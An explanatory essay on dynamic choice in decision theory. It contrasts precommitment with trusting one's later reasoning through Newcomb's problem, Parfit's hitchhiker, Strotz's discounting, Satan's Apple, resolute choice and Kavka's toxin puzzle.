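# Binding a future self or trusting its reasoning: commitment, policy and reflective consistency in decision theory

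## An agent that plans now and acts later

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Much of the theory deals with a single choice at one moment, but a plan is made at one time and carried out later, when the agent may know more, want something else or be in a different situation. The *earlier self* is the agent when it makes the plan, and the *later self* is the same agent when it has to carry the plan out.

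Philosophers, economists and psychologists study the trouble this causes as the problem of dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the familiar example of a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever she has a chance to save, first spends the money on one more small indulgence. No single indulgence does much harm, but together they may leave her poor in retirement. She could prevent her later selves from spending the money, say by having her employer divert part of her pay before she sees it. Decision theorists call this *binding*, or precommitment, which means that the earlier self removes a later option or makes it too unattractive to take. Or she could trust her later selves to save, because she thinks they will judge saving to be correct when the time comes. Decision theorists disagree about when an agent is entitled to this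 kind of trust.

### Expected utility and decision trees

To compare options whose results are uncertain, decision theorists give each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = P(outcome 1 if act) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2 if act) × U(outcome 2) + …

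The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a person whose favorite holiday destination is Cardiff, followed by Bangkok and then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If she is indifferent between this ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4 for her. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the greatest expected utility. In the puzzles below, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

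A *decision tree* represents choices that come in stages. It starts with the agent's first choice and has a branch for each option. Some branches end in an outcome, and others lead to a further choice, often after the agent has learned something new. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home to Ithaca, humiliated. Or he can sail free and then, while hearing the song, choose whether to carry on home or stay on the island for good.

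There are two ways to judge what Ulysses should do at that second point. He can rank whole plans from the root of the tree, where "sail free, then carry on home" comes first because it gets him to Ithaca without the ropes. Or he can rank only the acts open to him once the sirens are singing, and by then staying looks better. If he picks the top-ranked plan without asking whether he will carry it out, he makes what decision theorists call a *naive* choice and never gets home. Homer's Ulysses predicts that he would stay, so he has himself tied to the mast. This is a *sophisticated* choice, and it gets him home by the second-best plan.

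A *policy* is a plan that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. It is *ex ante optimal* if it is the best policy as judged before the relevant information arrives. The best policy can prescribe a different act from the one that is best when the time comes, even if the agent's desires do not change along the way as Ulysses's do.

### Newcomb's problem, with and without a lid

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that shows this, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to decision theory in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a very good record has already guessed what she will do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.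 The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected her to take both.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can affect what is in the opaque box. If that box is full with probability *p*, taking it alone has an expected value of *p* × 1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more. This holds for every value of *p*, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

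*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is treated as evidence. It is distinguished by how it interprets "if" in the formula for expected utility. An evidential decision theorist reads "the probability that the box is full if I take one" as the probability *given that* she takes one, which is 99%. The expected utility of taking one box is therefore 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes one.

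People who take one box tend to leave rich, and many readers think this settles the matter. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that anyone already facing the boxes still gets $1,000 more by taking both. The two camps have argued for more than fifty years, but they agree on one point. Suppose the agent could irrevocably resolve to take one box *before* the predictor looks at her. As Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory*, even a causal decision theorist should then do so, because her resolve would help to cause the million to be there. So a follower of CDT wants her later self to take one box, but once she is facing the boxes she wants to take both, even though her only goal throughout is money.

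In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. If the agent sees that both are full, CDT still recommends taking both. EDT now does too, because the agent can already see the million, and leaving the $1,000 would no longer be evidence of anything good. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that both kinds of agent would commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000 if they had warning. Without warning, they almost always find the second box empty, since the predictor knows how they reason.

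### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story with an ordinary motive has the same structure as the problems about glass boxes and uncanny predictors, which many people find too contrived to teach anything. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a great reward, payable at his house, if she will take him home. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him. The driver can see that he knows this, so she refuses, and he spends the night in the desert.

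Later writers raised the stakes and specified the amounts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying. A ride into the city is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the driver wants $1,000, which she would have to withdraw from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. (*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky's own short entry on the puzzle, casts the driver as Paul Ekman, who studied facial microexpressions.) Suppose the traveller can also buy a $50 device that makes it impossible for her to withhold the fare once she reaches the city. The outcomes are as follows, with zero for a traveller who never gets the ride.

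| Outcome | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|
| Left in the desert | 0 |
| Rescued, and pays | 999,000 |
| Rescued, pays, and has bought the device | 998,950 |

The tree has one more branch, on which she gets the ride and keeps her money, for the full 1,000,000. This branch causes the difficulty, and almost nobody reaches it if the driver is good at predicting who will pay.

Setting the device aside, we can first compare the policies from the traveller's position in the desert. If the driver picks up 99 in 100 of those who would pay and 1 in 100 of those who would not, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Paying is still the better policy, by $509,490 to $490,000, if the driver is right only 51 times in 100. The act looks different once the traveller is at the cash machine in the city. She has already been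 rescued, and paying would cost her $1,000. A follower of CDT sees no further benefit that paying could cause. A follower of EDT already knows she is in the city, so paying gives her no further evidence that she got there. Neither pays. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

The song changes what Ulysses wants, but the traveller wants the same things in the city as she did in the desert. Only her location, her knowledge and what a payment can still achieve have changed. In this respect she is like the agent in front of the two transparent boxes. The driver and the predictor each provide something worth $1,000,000 only if they expect the agent to give up $1,000 once it is safely in hand. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers feel one should pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect this is due to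 the framing, because the desert makes death vivid while the boxes make the money vivid, and because it is shabby to cheat someone who saved your life. Most people would pay for that last reason alone, but the puzzle is only interesting if the traveller cares about nothing except her life and her money, so gratitude and honesty have to be left out.

### Making the later self pay, and expecting it to

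Parfit argues that the traveller cannot solve her problem just by deciding, in the desert, that she will pay. If she knows that she never does what is worse for her, then she knows she will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what she knows she will not do. If she can sincerely decide to pay, she must already believe that her later self sometimes does what is worse for her. Something must therefore be true of her later self as well, and there are two quite different things it might be.

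One is that the earlier self has seen to it. The traveller buys the device, the driver sees that she has bought it, and the fare gets paid whatever the later self thinks of it. Hardware is only one way to do this. In the literature on dynamic choice the usual remedies are external incentives and tricks that cause a person to choose against her own preferences. A subtler one appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*: a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's problem might cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though, on CDT, taking one box is itself irrational. Nothing locks her in, and when the time comes she acts freely. All the same, the disposition belongs with the device. The earlier self put it there for its effects, and the later self acts on it without any reason that CDT would recognise as a good one. (Advocates of *resolute* choice,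 who hold that an agent can carry out an adopted plan although a fresh evaluation would favour departing from it, would object to this way of sorting the cases.)

Alternatively, the later self may pay because she thinks it correct to do so. Yudkowsky's entry describes such a traveller. She is *updateless*: she chooses the policy that is best by her prior beliefs, without first conditioning on what she has since observed. The best policy is to pay if she observes that she is in the city. When she arrives, she repeats the reasoning and gets the same answer, because the policy already covered her arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim for followers of their own proposal, functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if settling what her decision procedure will output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Such agents, they write, "simply act as they would have ideally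 precommitted to act". In the desert, a traveller of this kind does not need the device. She expects to pay much as she expects to get the same sum if she adds up a column of figures again tomorrow.

The two travellers may be impossible to tell apart by what they do. Each gets the ride, walks to the cash machine and hands over $1,000. The one who bound herself is $50 poorer, but even that difference disappears if the binding was free, as a habit from childhood might be. They would act differently if the device broke during the drive in a way that neither the driver nor the traveller could have foreseen. The first traveller would arrive, find that she was free to keep the money, and keep it, while the second, who never relied on a device, would still pay.

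This also means that an earlier self cannot choose between the two attitudes as she likes. To expect payment, she needs grounds for thinking that her later self will reason in a way that leads her to pay. A committed causal decision theorist has good grounds for thinking that hers will not, so the $50 is well worth spending. One could also doubt that the second traveller reasons well, since she gives away $1,000 when she already has everything it was supposed to buy.

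Two notions of consistency bear on the choice between these attitudes. An agent has *dynamic consistency* if she never departs from a plan she has adopted, though some writers, including Yudkowsky, reserve the term for an agent who has no use for commitments. A decision procedure has *reflective consistency* if someone who uses it would not wish to replace it with another. The traveller with the device keeps to her plan, so she is dynamically consistent in the looser sense. But she spent $50 to guard against her own later reasoning, and she would have chosen to become a person who pays on her own judgement if she could have done so for less. Her procedure is therefore not reflectively consistent. The traveller who expects herself to pay has no reason, at least in this case, to want a different procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares count this heavily in favour of her way of deciding. Some causal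 decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that CDT lacks reflective consistency in such cases but deny that this is a defect.

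## Predict the later self, and bind it where possible

A causal decision theorist of this kind treats what the traveller will do at the cash machine as something to predict, much like whether it will rain in the city tonight. The traveller may be able to change her later behaviour, for instance with the $50 device. If she can't, she has to plan around it. She must not choose her present act on the assumption that her later self will behave better than she expects.

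### Precommitment and consistent planning

This way of thinking owes much to economics. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of wealth to spend over a period of time and picks the plan that now looks best. Will she stick to it if she is free to reconsider and nothing unexpected happens? Strotz showed that she generally will not, because of the way people discount satisfactions that lie in the future. If we count in whole years, the value she gives a plan at time τ is

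V(τ) = the sum, over all years t, of λ(t − τ) × u(t)

where u(t) is her satisfaction from what she consumes in year t and λ is the weight she gives it. The weight depends on t − τ, the distance between that year and the present, so it changes as the year approaches.

Suppose that in 1956 she gives a satisfaction one year away 60% of its full weight, and one two years away 50%. She can have 10 units of satisfaction in 1957 or 14 in 1958. In 1956 she compares 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 0.5 × 14 = 7 and plans to wait. In 1957 she compares 10 with 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 and doesn't wait, though she has learned nothing new. Strotz proved that plans are sure to survive reconsideration only if λ(t) = k^t, so that each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. If that proportion is 20%, she compares 8 with 8.96 in 1956 and 10 with 11.2 in 1957, and waits both times. Strotz called this the harmony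 case and thought that most of us have to learn to discount this way.

Anyone else is in conflict with her later self. If she doesn't notice the conflict, she makes naive choices and becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. If she does notice, she can precommit, or she can do what he called consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan that she will not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his salary over twelve months of the year rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people don't precommit more often because they don't know what they will want later or what opportunities will turn up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

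On this account, neither self makes a mistake, because it is rational today both to drop yesterday's plan and to restrict tomorrow's choices. Strotz described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared her to a family of brothers who control an estate one after another. Each brother knows he will soon be gone, so he may set up an irrevocable trust or favour the relatives he likes while he still can.

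### Working back from the last choice

The economist Hammond later gave a starker example, the potential addict, in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). Lotito sets out the addict's preferences in *Resolute Choice in interaction*. She can abstain from a drug or try it, and if she tries it, she can then stop or carry on. At the outset she would most like to try it and stop. Abstaining comes second and addiction last. Once she has tried the drug, however, she will prefer carrying on to stopping. If she is naive, she tries the drug planning to stop and ends up addicted, the outcome she ranked last. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and abstains.

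She gets there by reasoning backwards, which game theorists call backward induction. She starts at the last choice on each branch of the tree and predicts what she will do there, given what she will want and believe at that point. She rules out the options she will not take, then moves back one choice and does the same, treating her predictions about later choices as fixed. At the root, only plans that she would carry out are left, and she picks the best of them.

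We can apply this to Parfit's hitchhiker, first without the device. Her last choice is at the cash machine. If she follows CDT, she predicts that she will keep her money there, so she rules out any plan that includes paying. If the driver predicts correctly 99 times in 100, a policy of paying would be worth $989,010 to her in the desert, but she can no longer choose it. She is left with a policy of refusing, which is worth $10,000.

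If the device is for sale, the tree has another branch at the root. On that branch she can't withhold the fare, so she has no choice in the city to predict. Buying the device is worth $989,010 − $50 = $988,960, so she buys it. She should buy it at any price below $979,010, if she could raise the money. An opponent will say that something is wrong with her considered judgement if she would pay that much for protection against it. A sophisticated chooser replies that she would pay that much only because the ride is worth so much to her.

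Accurate prediction can also leave every one of a person's selves worse off. Lotito describes a game with three choices in a row, which we can read as a single person whose tastes alternate. She can stop at once and get outcome *d*, stop at the second choice and get *c*, or go on to the third and choose between *b* and *a*. From best to worst, she ranks the outcomes *b*, *a*, *d*, *c* at the first and third choices, and *a*, *d*, *c*, *b* at the second. Working backwards, she sees that she would pick *b* at the third choice. Because *b* is her worst outcome at the second choice, she would stop there and get *c*. She therefore stops at once and gets *d*, although she prefers *a* to *d* at all three choices. Lotito cites a proof by the economist Grout that any tree with at least three choices in a row can produce such losses, given suitable preferences. A defender of sophisticated choice has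 to accept the loss, because unless the person can bind herself, she would take *b* at the third choice whatever she wishes at the first.

### When preferences stay the same

Strotz's spender and the potential addict depart from their plans because what they want changes. The hitchhiker wants the same things throughout, yet she still would not carry out a plan to pay.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) distinguishes plans that are *rationally choosable* from plans that are *rationally implementable*. A plan is choosable if the agent could rationally choose it, supposing she could choose among whole plans and be sure of following her choice. It is implementable if, at each point, she could rationally choose the act it prescribes. Under CDT, "get the ride, then pay" is choosable in the desert but not implementable, because paying is not rational once she is at the cash machine.

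The traveller in the city has new information, since she knows that she is safe, but the difference can arise without any. Schwarz discusses a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Newcomb Insurance, in which the agent learns nothing relevant between her two choices. As in Newcomb's problem, she takes the opaque box alone or takes both boxes, but the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take one box. Before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the predictor was right about her. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are as follows.

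| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the predictor expected, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong". Likewise, taking both and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". So if a causal decision theorist could choose both acts at once, she would not settle on either plan that includes betting "right". But if she takes her boxes first and then faces the bet by itself, she bets "right", because she is almost certain that the predictor foresaw what she did. Her desires have not changed, and she has learned only what she chose, which she could have known in advance.

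Schwarz explains the mismatch by what the agent controls at each moment. She does not choose her bet when she chooses her boxes, and he thinks she should treat her future acts like another person's. He compares her to a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. A player who defects may know that another combination of moves would have been better for her, but she could not bring it about. Judging the agent in Newcomb Insurance by whole plans wrongly assumes that she controls her later bet when she chooses her boxes.

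Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a variant in which the agent should not take that control, even if she can get it. She may now also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. If she could fix both acts in advance, the only plan she could stand by would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. She could not stand by taking one box and betting "right", because once she settled on it, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would look better. If she chooses one step at a time, she knows that she will bet "right" later whichever boxes she takes, so she can sincerely intend to take one box. The predictor foresees this, and she gets $125.

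This result depends on Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, in which an agent finds the acts that still seem best once she has settled on them, then picks the most promising. He grants that a more permissive version, which allows any such act, does not create the mismatch in this example. Such cases are also rare, but they show that the advice to bind one's later self is only as good as the forecast it relies on. Here the forecast is that having the power to bind will cost her $50.

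### What a later self owes an earlier one

Schwarz's comparison with another person comes close to a general theory of rationality. Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that, in judging whether a person is rational, the relation between her at one time and her at another is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Lenman, reviewing Hedden's book on the subject in *Reasons without Humans*, divides the view into two claims. *Synchronicity* is the claim that each requirement of rationality concerns a single time. *Impartiality* is the claim that, in working out how you rationally ought to be now, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

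Hedden argues partly from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a person splits into two, and it is unclear whether either of them is the one who made this morning's plan. If people had to keep to their earlier plans simply because the plans were theirs, these two could not know what to do until they had solved a problem in metaphysics. Hedden also relies on a moderate internalism, roughly the idea that what is rational for someone depends on how things are from her point of view. Two people who now have the same beliefs and desires should then be under the same rational requirements, even if only one of them made a plan yesterday.

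On this view the traveller's resolve in the desert gives her no more reason to pay than a stranger's resolve that she should. Her memory of making a plan can still be some evidence that the plan was good, as a sensible friend's advice would be. The earlier self may also have changed the situation, by buying the device or telling someone who will be angry if she doesn't pay. But deciding to pay does not itself change the situation in this way, and DiGiovanni, who applies the view to commitments, stresses that merely intending a later act does not bind anyone to it. Hedden's view is compatible with binding, because an earlier self can bribe, persuade or restrain a later one, as people do with one another.

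The view is hardest to accept for long projects. A review of *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which takes years and needs a fairly stable intention. A time-slice theorist can reply that a third-year student has plenty of reasons to go on that don't come from her earlier decision. She has passed two years of courses and has only one to go, and changing subject would be expensive. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how she should reason while a plan is still incomplete. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one requirement that extends over time, which is to fill in the details of a plan made only in outline. Hedden had already allowed in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided that they derive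 from requirements on single moments.

### Satan's Apple

If later selves are like other people, they may fail to cooperate even when all of them want the same thing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case where this is disastrous. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can eat the pieces in peace if she takes only finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, though she keeps the apple.

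*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns numerical values to the outcomes. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is worth 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Satan makes his second offer 30 seconds after the first, his third 15 seconds after that, and so on, and so makes all his offers within a minute. If Eve takes the first *n* pieces and stops, she gets 1 − 1/2^*n*, which is almost 1 for 100 pieces. If she takes none she gets 0, and if she takes them all she gets 1 − 10 = −9.

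Backward induction can't start here because there is no last piece, but Eve doesn't need it. Suppose she is considering piece *n* and is sure that her choice will not affect what she does about the others. If she takes finitely many of the others, taking piece *n* will not get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway. In both cases she gains 1/2^*n* by taking piece *n*, so she should take it, and the same reasoning applies to every piece. Eve can foresee before eating anything that she will take every piece and be expelled, but knowing this doesn't help her.

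Arntzenius and colleagues show that Eve's trouble depends on having to decide piece by piece. If she made one decision about the whole apple, she would not have to take everything, even though each piece is worth taking. If she had finitely many options, the best one would include every such piece, but with infinitely many there may be no best option. Whatever finite number of pieces she chooses, one more would be better, so she should just pick a large number. If she can bind herself, she is in the same position at the first offer and could commit to taking a million pieces and no more.

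Without that power, her choice should depend on what she believes about her own habits. If she thinks that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if none of her choices influences any later one, she is rationally required to take every piece and so lose her place in the Garden. A revocable plan to stop after a million pieces would not help, because when Satan offers her the next one, she will have the same reason to take it that she had for all the others.

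To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite number of advisors, who sit in separate cubicles and each decide about one piece. Advisor 37 wants only what is best for Eve and cannot influence the other advisors. Whatever they do, Eve is better off with piece 37, so he should advise her to take it. It is hard to find fault with him or with any of his colleagues. (If the advisors are alike, an evidential decision theorist might tell him to refuse, because his refusal would be evidence that the others refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and do not accept this as a reason.)

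They conclude that Eve loses because she can't bind herself, and that this inability is not a defect in her rationality. Ulysses needed to be bound because the sirens were going to distort his values, but Eve needs binding even though her values never change and she reasons correctly throughout. The binding would also have to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she still had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

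Philosophers often argue that someone's preferences are irrational because she would accept a money pump, a series of trades that together leave her worse off. Eve accepts such a series, so if she is rational, accepting one can't always be a sign of irrationality. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, note that agents like her are open to a money pump although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues accept the parallel result for bets, that a guaranteed loss from infinitely many bets does not show that the bettor's beliefs are unreasonable.

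### Is inability to bind an excuse?

Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the *Binding Principle*. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle.

Meacham first argues that the power to bind oneself must be more than willpower, the ability to carry out whatever one has planned. More willpower would not help an Eve who always follows standard decision theory. If her plan conforms to the theory, she does what she would have done anyway, and if it does not, she can't carry it out without ceasing to follow the theory. So the defence needs binding to consist of extra acts, each of which takes her straight to the outcome that some course of action would have led to. Meacham objects that these acts give Eve more options and so change her decision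 problem. The claim that she would have been all right if she could bind herself is therefore about a different situation from the one she is in.

He supports this with a problem from the philosophers Gibbard and Harper. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, who is very good at predictions, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to be. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, his chance of survival would rise from almost nothing to one half. But a theory that handles the problem well with a coin can still be criticized for what it recommends without one.

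The trouble with binding also arises without infinity, as a longer version of the story shows. The man stands in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. He is tired and thirsty. If he follows CDT, he sets off for one city, becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, and turns round, then does the same in the other direction. He can predict that he will waste four hours like this before the jackals force him to decide. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and walk there. A follower of EDT would also walk straight to a city, but without binding himself, because on EDT his growing confidence that Death is waiting there gives him no reason to turn back.

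The objection that adding binding acts changes the problem is not quite enough by itself. A defender of Arntzenius and colleagues can say that adding them is like changing one factor in an experiment, and since Eve's disaster then disappears, the lack of binding acts was responsible for it. Meacham replies that omniscience would be useful too, and we don't ignore a theory's bad results for people who lack it. But we do ignore some of those results. If someone loses a sensible bet because of a fact she couldn't have known, we don't blame her reasoning, because what matters is whether she could have done better with what she had.

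Meacham accepts a principle of just this kind, which he calls *Ought Implies Can (Binding)*. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then it is no fault in a particular rule that it doesn't avoid it. He denies that this helps standard decision theory, because some rules do avoid the disasters without binding. EDT is enough for the man in the desert. For Eve he offers a rule of his own, on which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. (The excuse may not even be available in every case where CDT does badly. As Meacham (2009), in a draft of *Binding and Its Consequences*, notes, binding is no use in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born.)

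His answer is weaker than it looks in Eve's case. He concedes in a note that his rule only *permits* her to stop. For every piece, some excellent plan includes taking it and stopping later, so the rule never requires her to refuse. She can follow the rule, take every piece and still lose her place in the Garden. That is better than a rule that requires her to take every piece, but rules that give weight to an earlier plan help her more, because they require her to stop where she planned to, provided that she made a plan.

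Whether Eve can avoid the result also depends on whether we consider her over the whole minute or at a single moment. She can avoid it over the whole minute by refusing every piece, but she can't avoid it at any one moment, because refusing a single piece never turns an infinite number of pieces into a finite one. If rationality concerns what a person does over time, she could have done better and has no excuse. If it concerns what she does at each moment, as Hedden holds, "ought implies can" excuses her at every moment. Arntzenius and colleagues take the second view, arguing that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole sequences would not motivate anyone.

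Meacham's rule doesn't have that weakness, since it too prescribes particular acts at particular times. But suppose Eve planned to stop after a million pieces, and Satan is now holding out the next one. If she refuses it, she loses a very small piece of apple and does nothing to prevent her expulsion. Anyone who thinks she should refuse has to explain what reason she has to do so.

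## Plans and resolutions as reasons for the later self

If Eve has a reason to refuse the next piece, it must come from her plan to stop before it. Several philosophers think plans can give reasons even when nothing enforces them, but they disagree about which plans do so and why.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out a theory of *resolute choice* in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan she likes best at the outset and carries it out, even if she would choose something else by considering her options afresh. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) illustrates the appeal of this with the example of a woman on a coffee break. At the start of the break, she would most like to stream one episode of a television show and then go back to work. Her second choice is to watch nothing, and her last is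 to watch two episodes, because she wouldn't get her work done. After the first episode, she will most want to watch another, though she will still prefer one episode to none. Later she will return to her original ranking.

If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she won't stop at one episode, so she watches none. Yet she prefers one episode to none at every point during the break. Thoma compares her to someone who pays for a commitment device, because she gives up the first episode to protect herself from the second. A resolute woman watches one episode without making such a sacrifice. In *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, Etchart-Vincent (2002) gives some everyday examples of such sacrifices, including a slimming club subscription and the reputation for poor hospitality that a person may get by throwing out all her wine.

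McClennen defends resoluteness only where, by the agent's own ranking at each time, it leaves her better off at some times than sophisticated choice would and worse off at none. His argument applies to the person with alternating tastes, who stopped at once and got *d* although she preferred *a* to *d* at all three choices. If she is resolute, she can go on to the third choice and pick *a*, even though she would by then prefer *b*. The argument does not support a plan to get *b*, her favourite at the outset, because she ranks *b* below *d* at the second choice.

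To pick *a* at the third choice, she has to reject *separability*, the principle that an agent should make a later choice as if the decision tree began there. Backward induction depends on separability because it settles the last choice without considering what led up to it.

One of the main arguments for expected utility also depends on separability. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the *independence axiom*, which says that if she likes P at least as much as Q, she must also like a gamble between P and R at least as much as the same gamble with Q in place of P. Hammond proved that, given some technical assumptions, an agent who accepts separability can be sure of keeping to her plans only if she satisfies this axiom. If she violates it, she may be open to a money pump. McClennen questions two premises of such exploitation arguments, which *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation"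 Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* identifies as separability and a principle called plan reduction. An agent who gives up separability can violate the independence axiom and still do what she planned.

### Willpower or a different judgement

Etchart-Vincent retells a story by the economist Mark Machina about a mother who has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This preference violates the independence axiom, under which a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as each of them. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If his mother ignored the first toss and considered only the choice in front of her, she would agree, because she still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the gift. She would agree again after every later toss,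 and nobody would ever get the gift. Instead, she tells him that he has already had his chance.

The mother needs no willpower to give Abigail the gift, because she thinks that, now the toss has taken place, this is the best thing to do. The woman on her coffee break, by contrast, may turn off the show while still thinking that a second episode would be better. People call both of them resolute, but the woman on her break has a power of internal commitment, while the mother evaluates her options in a way that takes account of how she reached them.

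This difference affects whether the earlier self binds the later one or trusts her. If Parfit's hitchhiker has a power to act against her own judgement, it works much like a free version of the $50 device, because she pays the fare whatever she thinks about it in the city. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) object that this understates her agency when she acts, and compare her to a machine locked into its plan. A hitchhiker who evaluates her options as the mother does would pay because she thinks paying is best, given how she got to the city. Her earlier self can trust her to pay and doesn't need a device.

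McClennen wanted resolute choice to rest on more than willpower. According to Etchart-Vincent, he thought that an agent can be resolute if her earlier and later selves both expect to gain from it, and that seeing this is enough to make them cooperate. The later self would then have a reason of her own. But once the traveller is in the city, she already has what she stood to gain, and it isn't obvious why remembering how she got it should move her to pay. Etchart-Vincent notes that intending to be resolute may not be enough if the agent has no good reason to act resolutely when the time comes.

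### The toxin puzzle

Kavka isolated this difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention. If she has it, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind.

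| | Drinks the toxin | Does not drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| Does not intend to | A day's illness | Nothing |

She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But whether or not she has the money by the afternoon, she will do better not to drink. She knows this at midnight, so she expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how she could then intend to. She also can't decide to form the intention now and drop it in the morning, because that is already a plan not to drink. The contract forbids her to bind herself, for example by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink, or by pledging all her money in that case to the political party she likes least. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

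Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. He took an intention to be a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act. The woman has excellent reasons to *intend* to drink, but none to drink. This conflict means she must give something up, possibly her correct belief that she doesn't need to drink to get the money. Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about what prevents her from forming the intention.

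*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) offers a way to deny that she has no reason to drink. Gauthier describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so he gains nothing by returning her help once he has had it. She will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her in return. If he thinks he will have no good reason to help her, he can't give that assurance, and he harvests alone.

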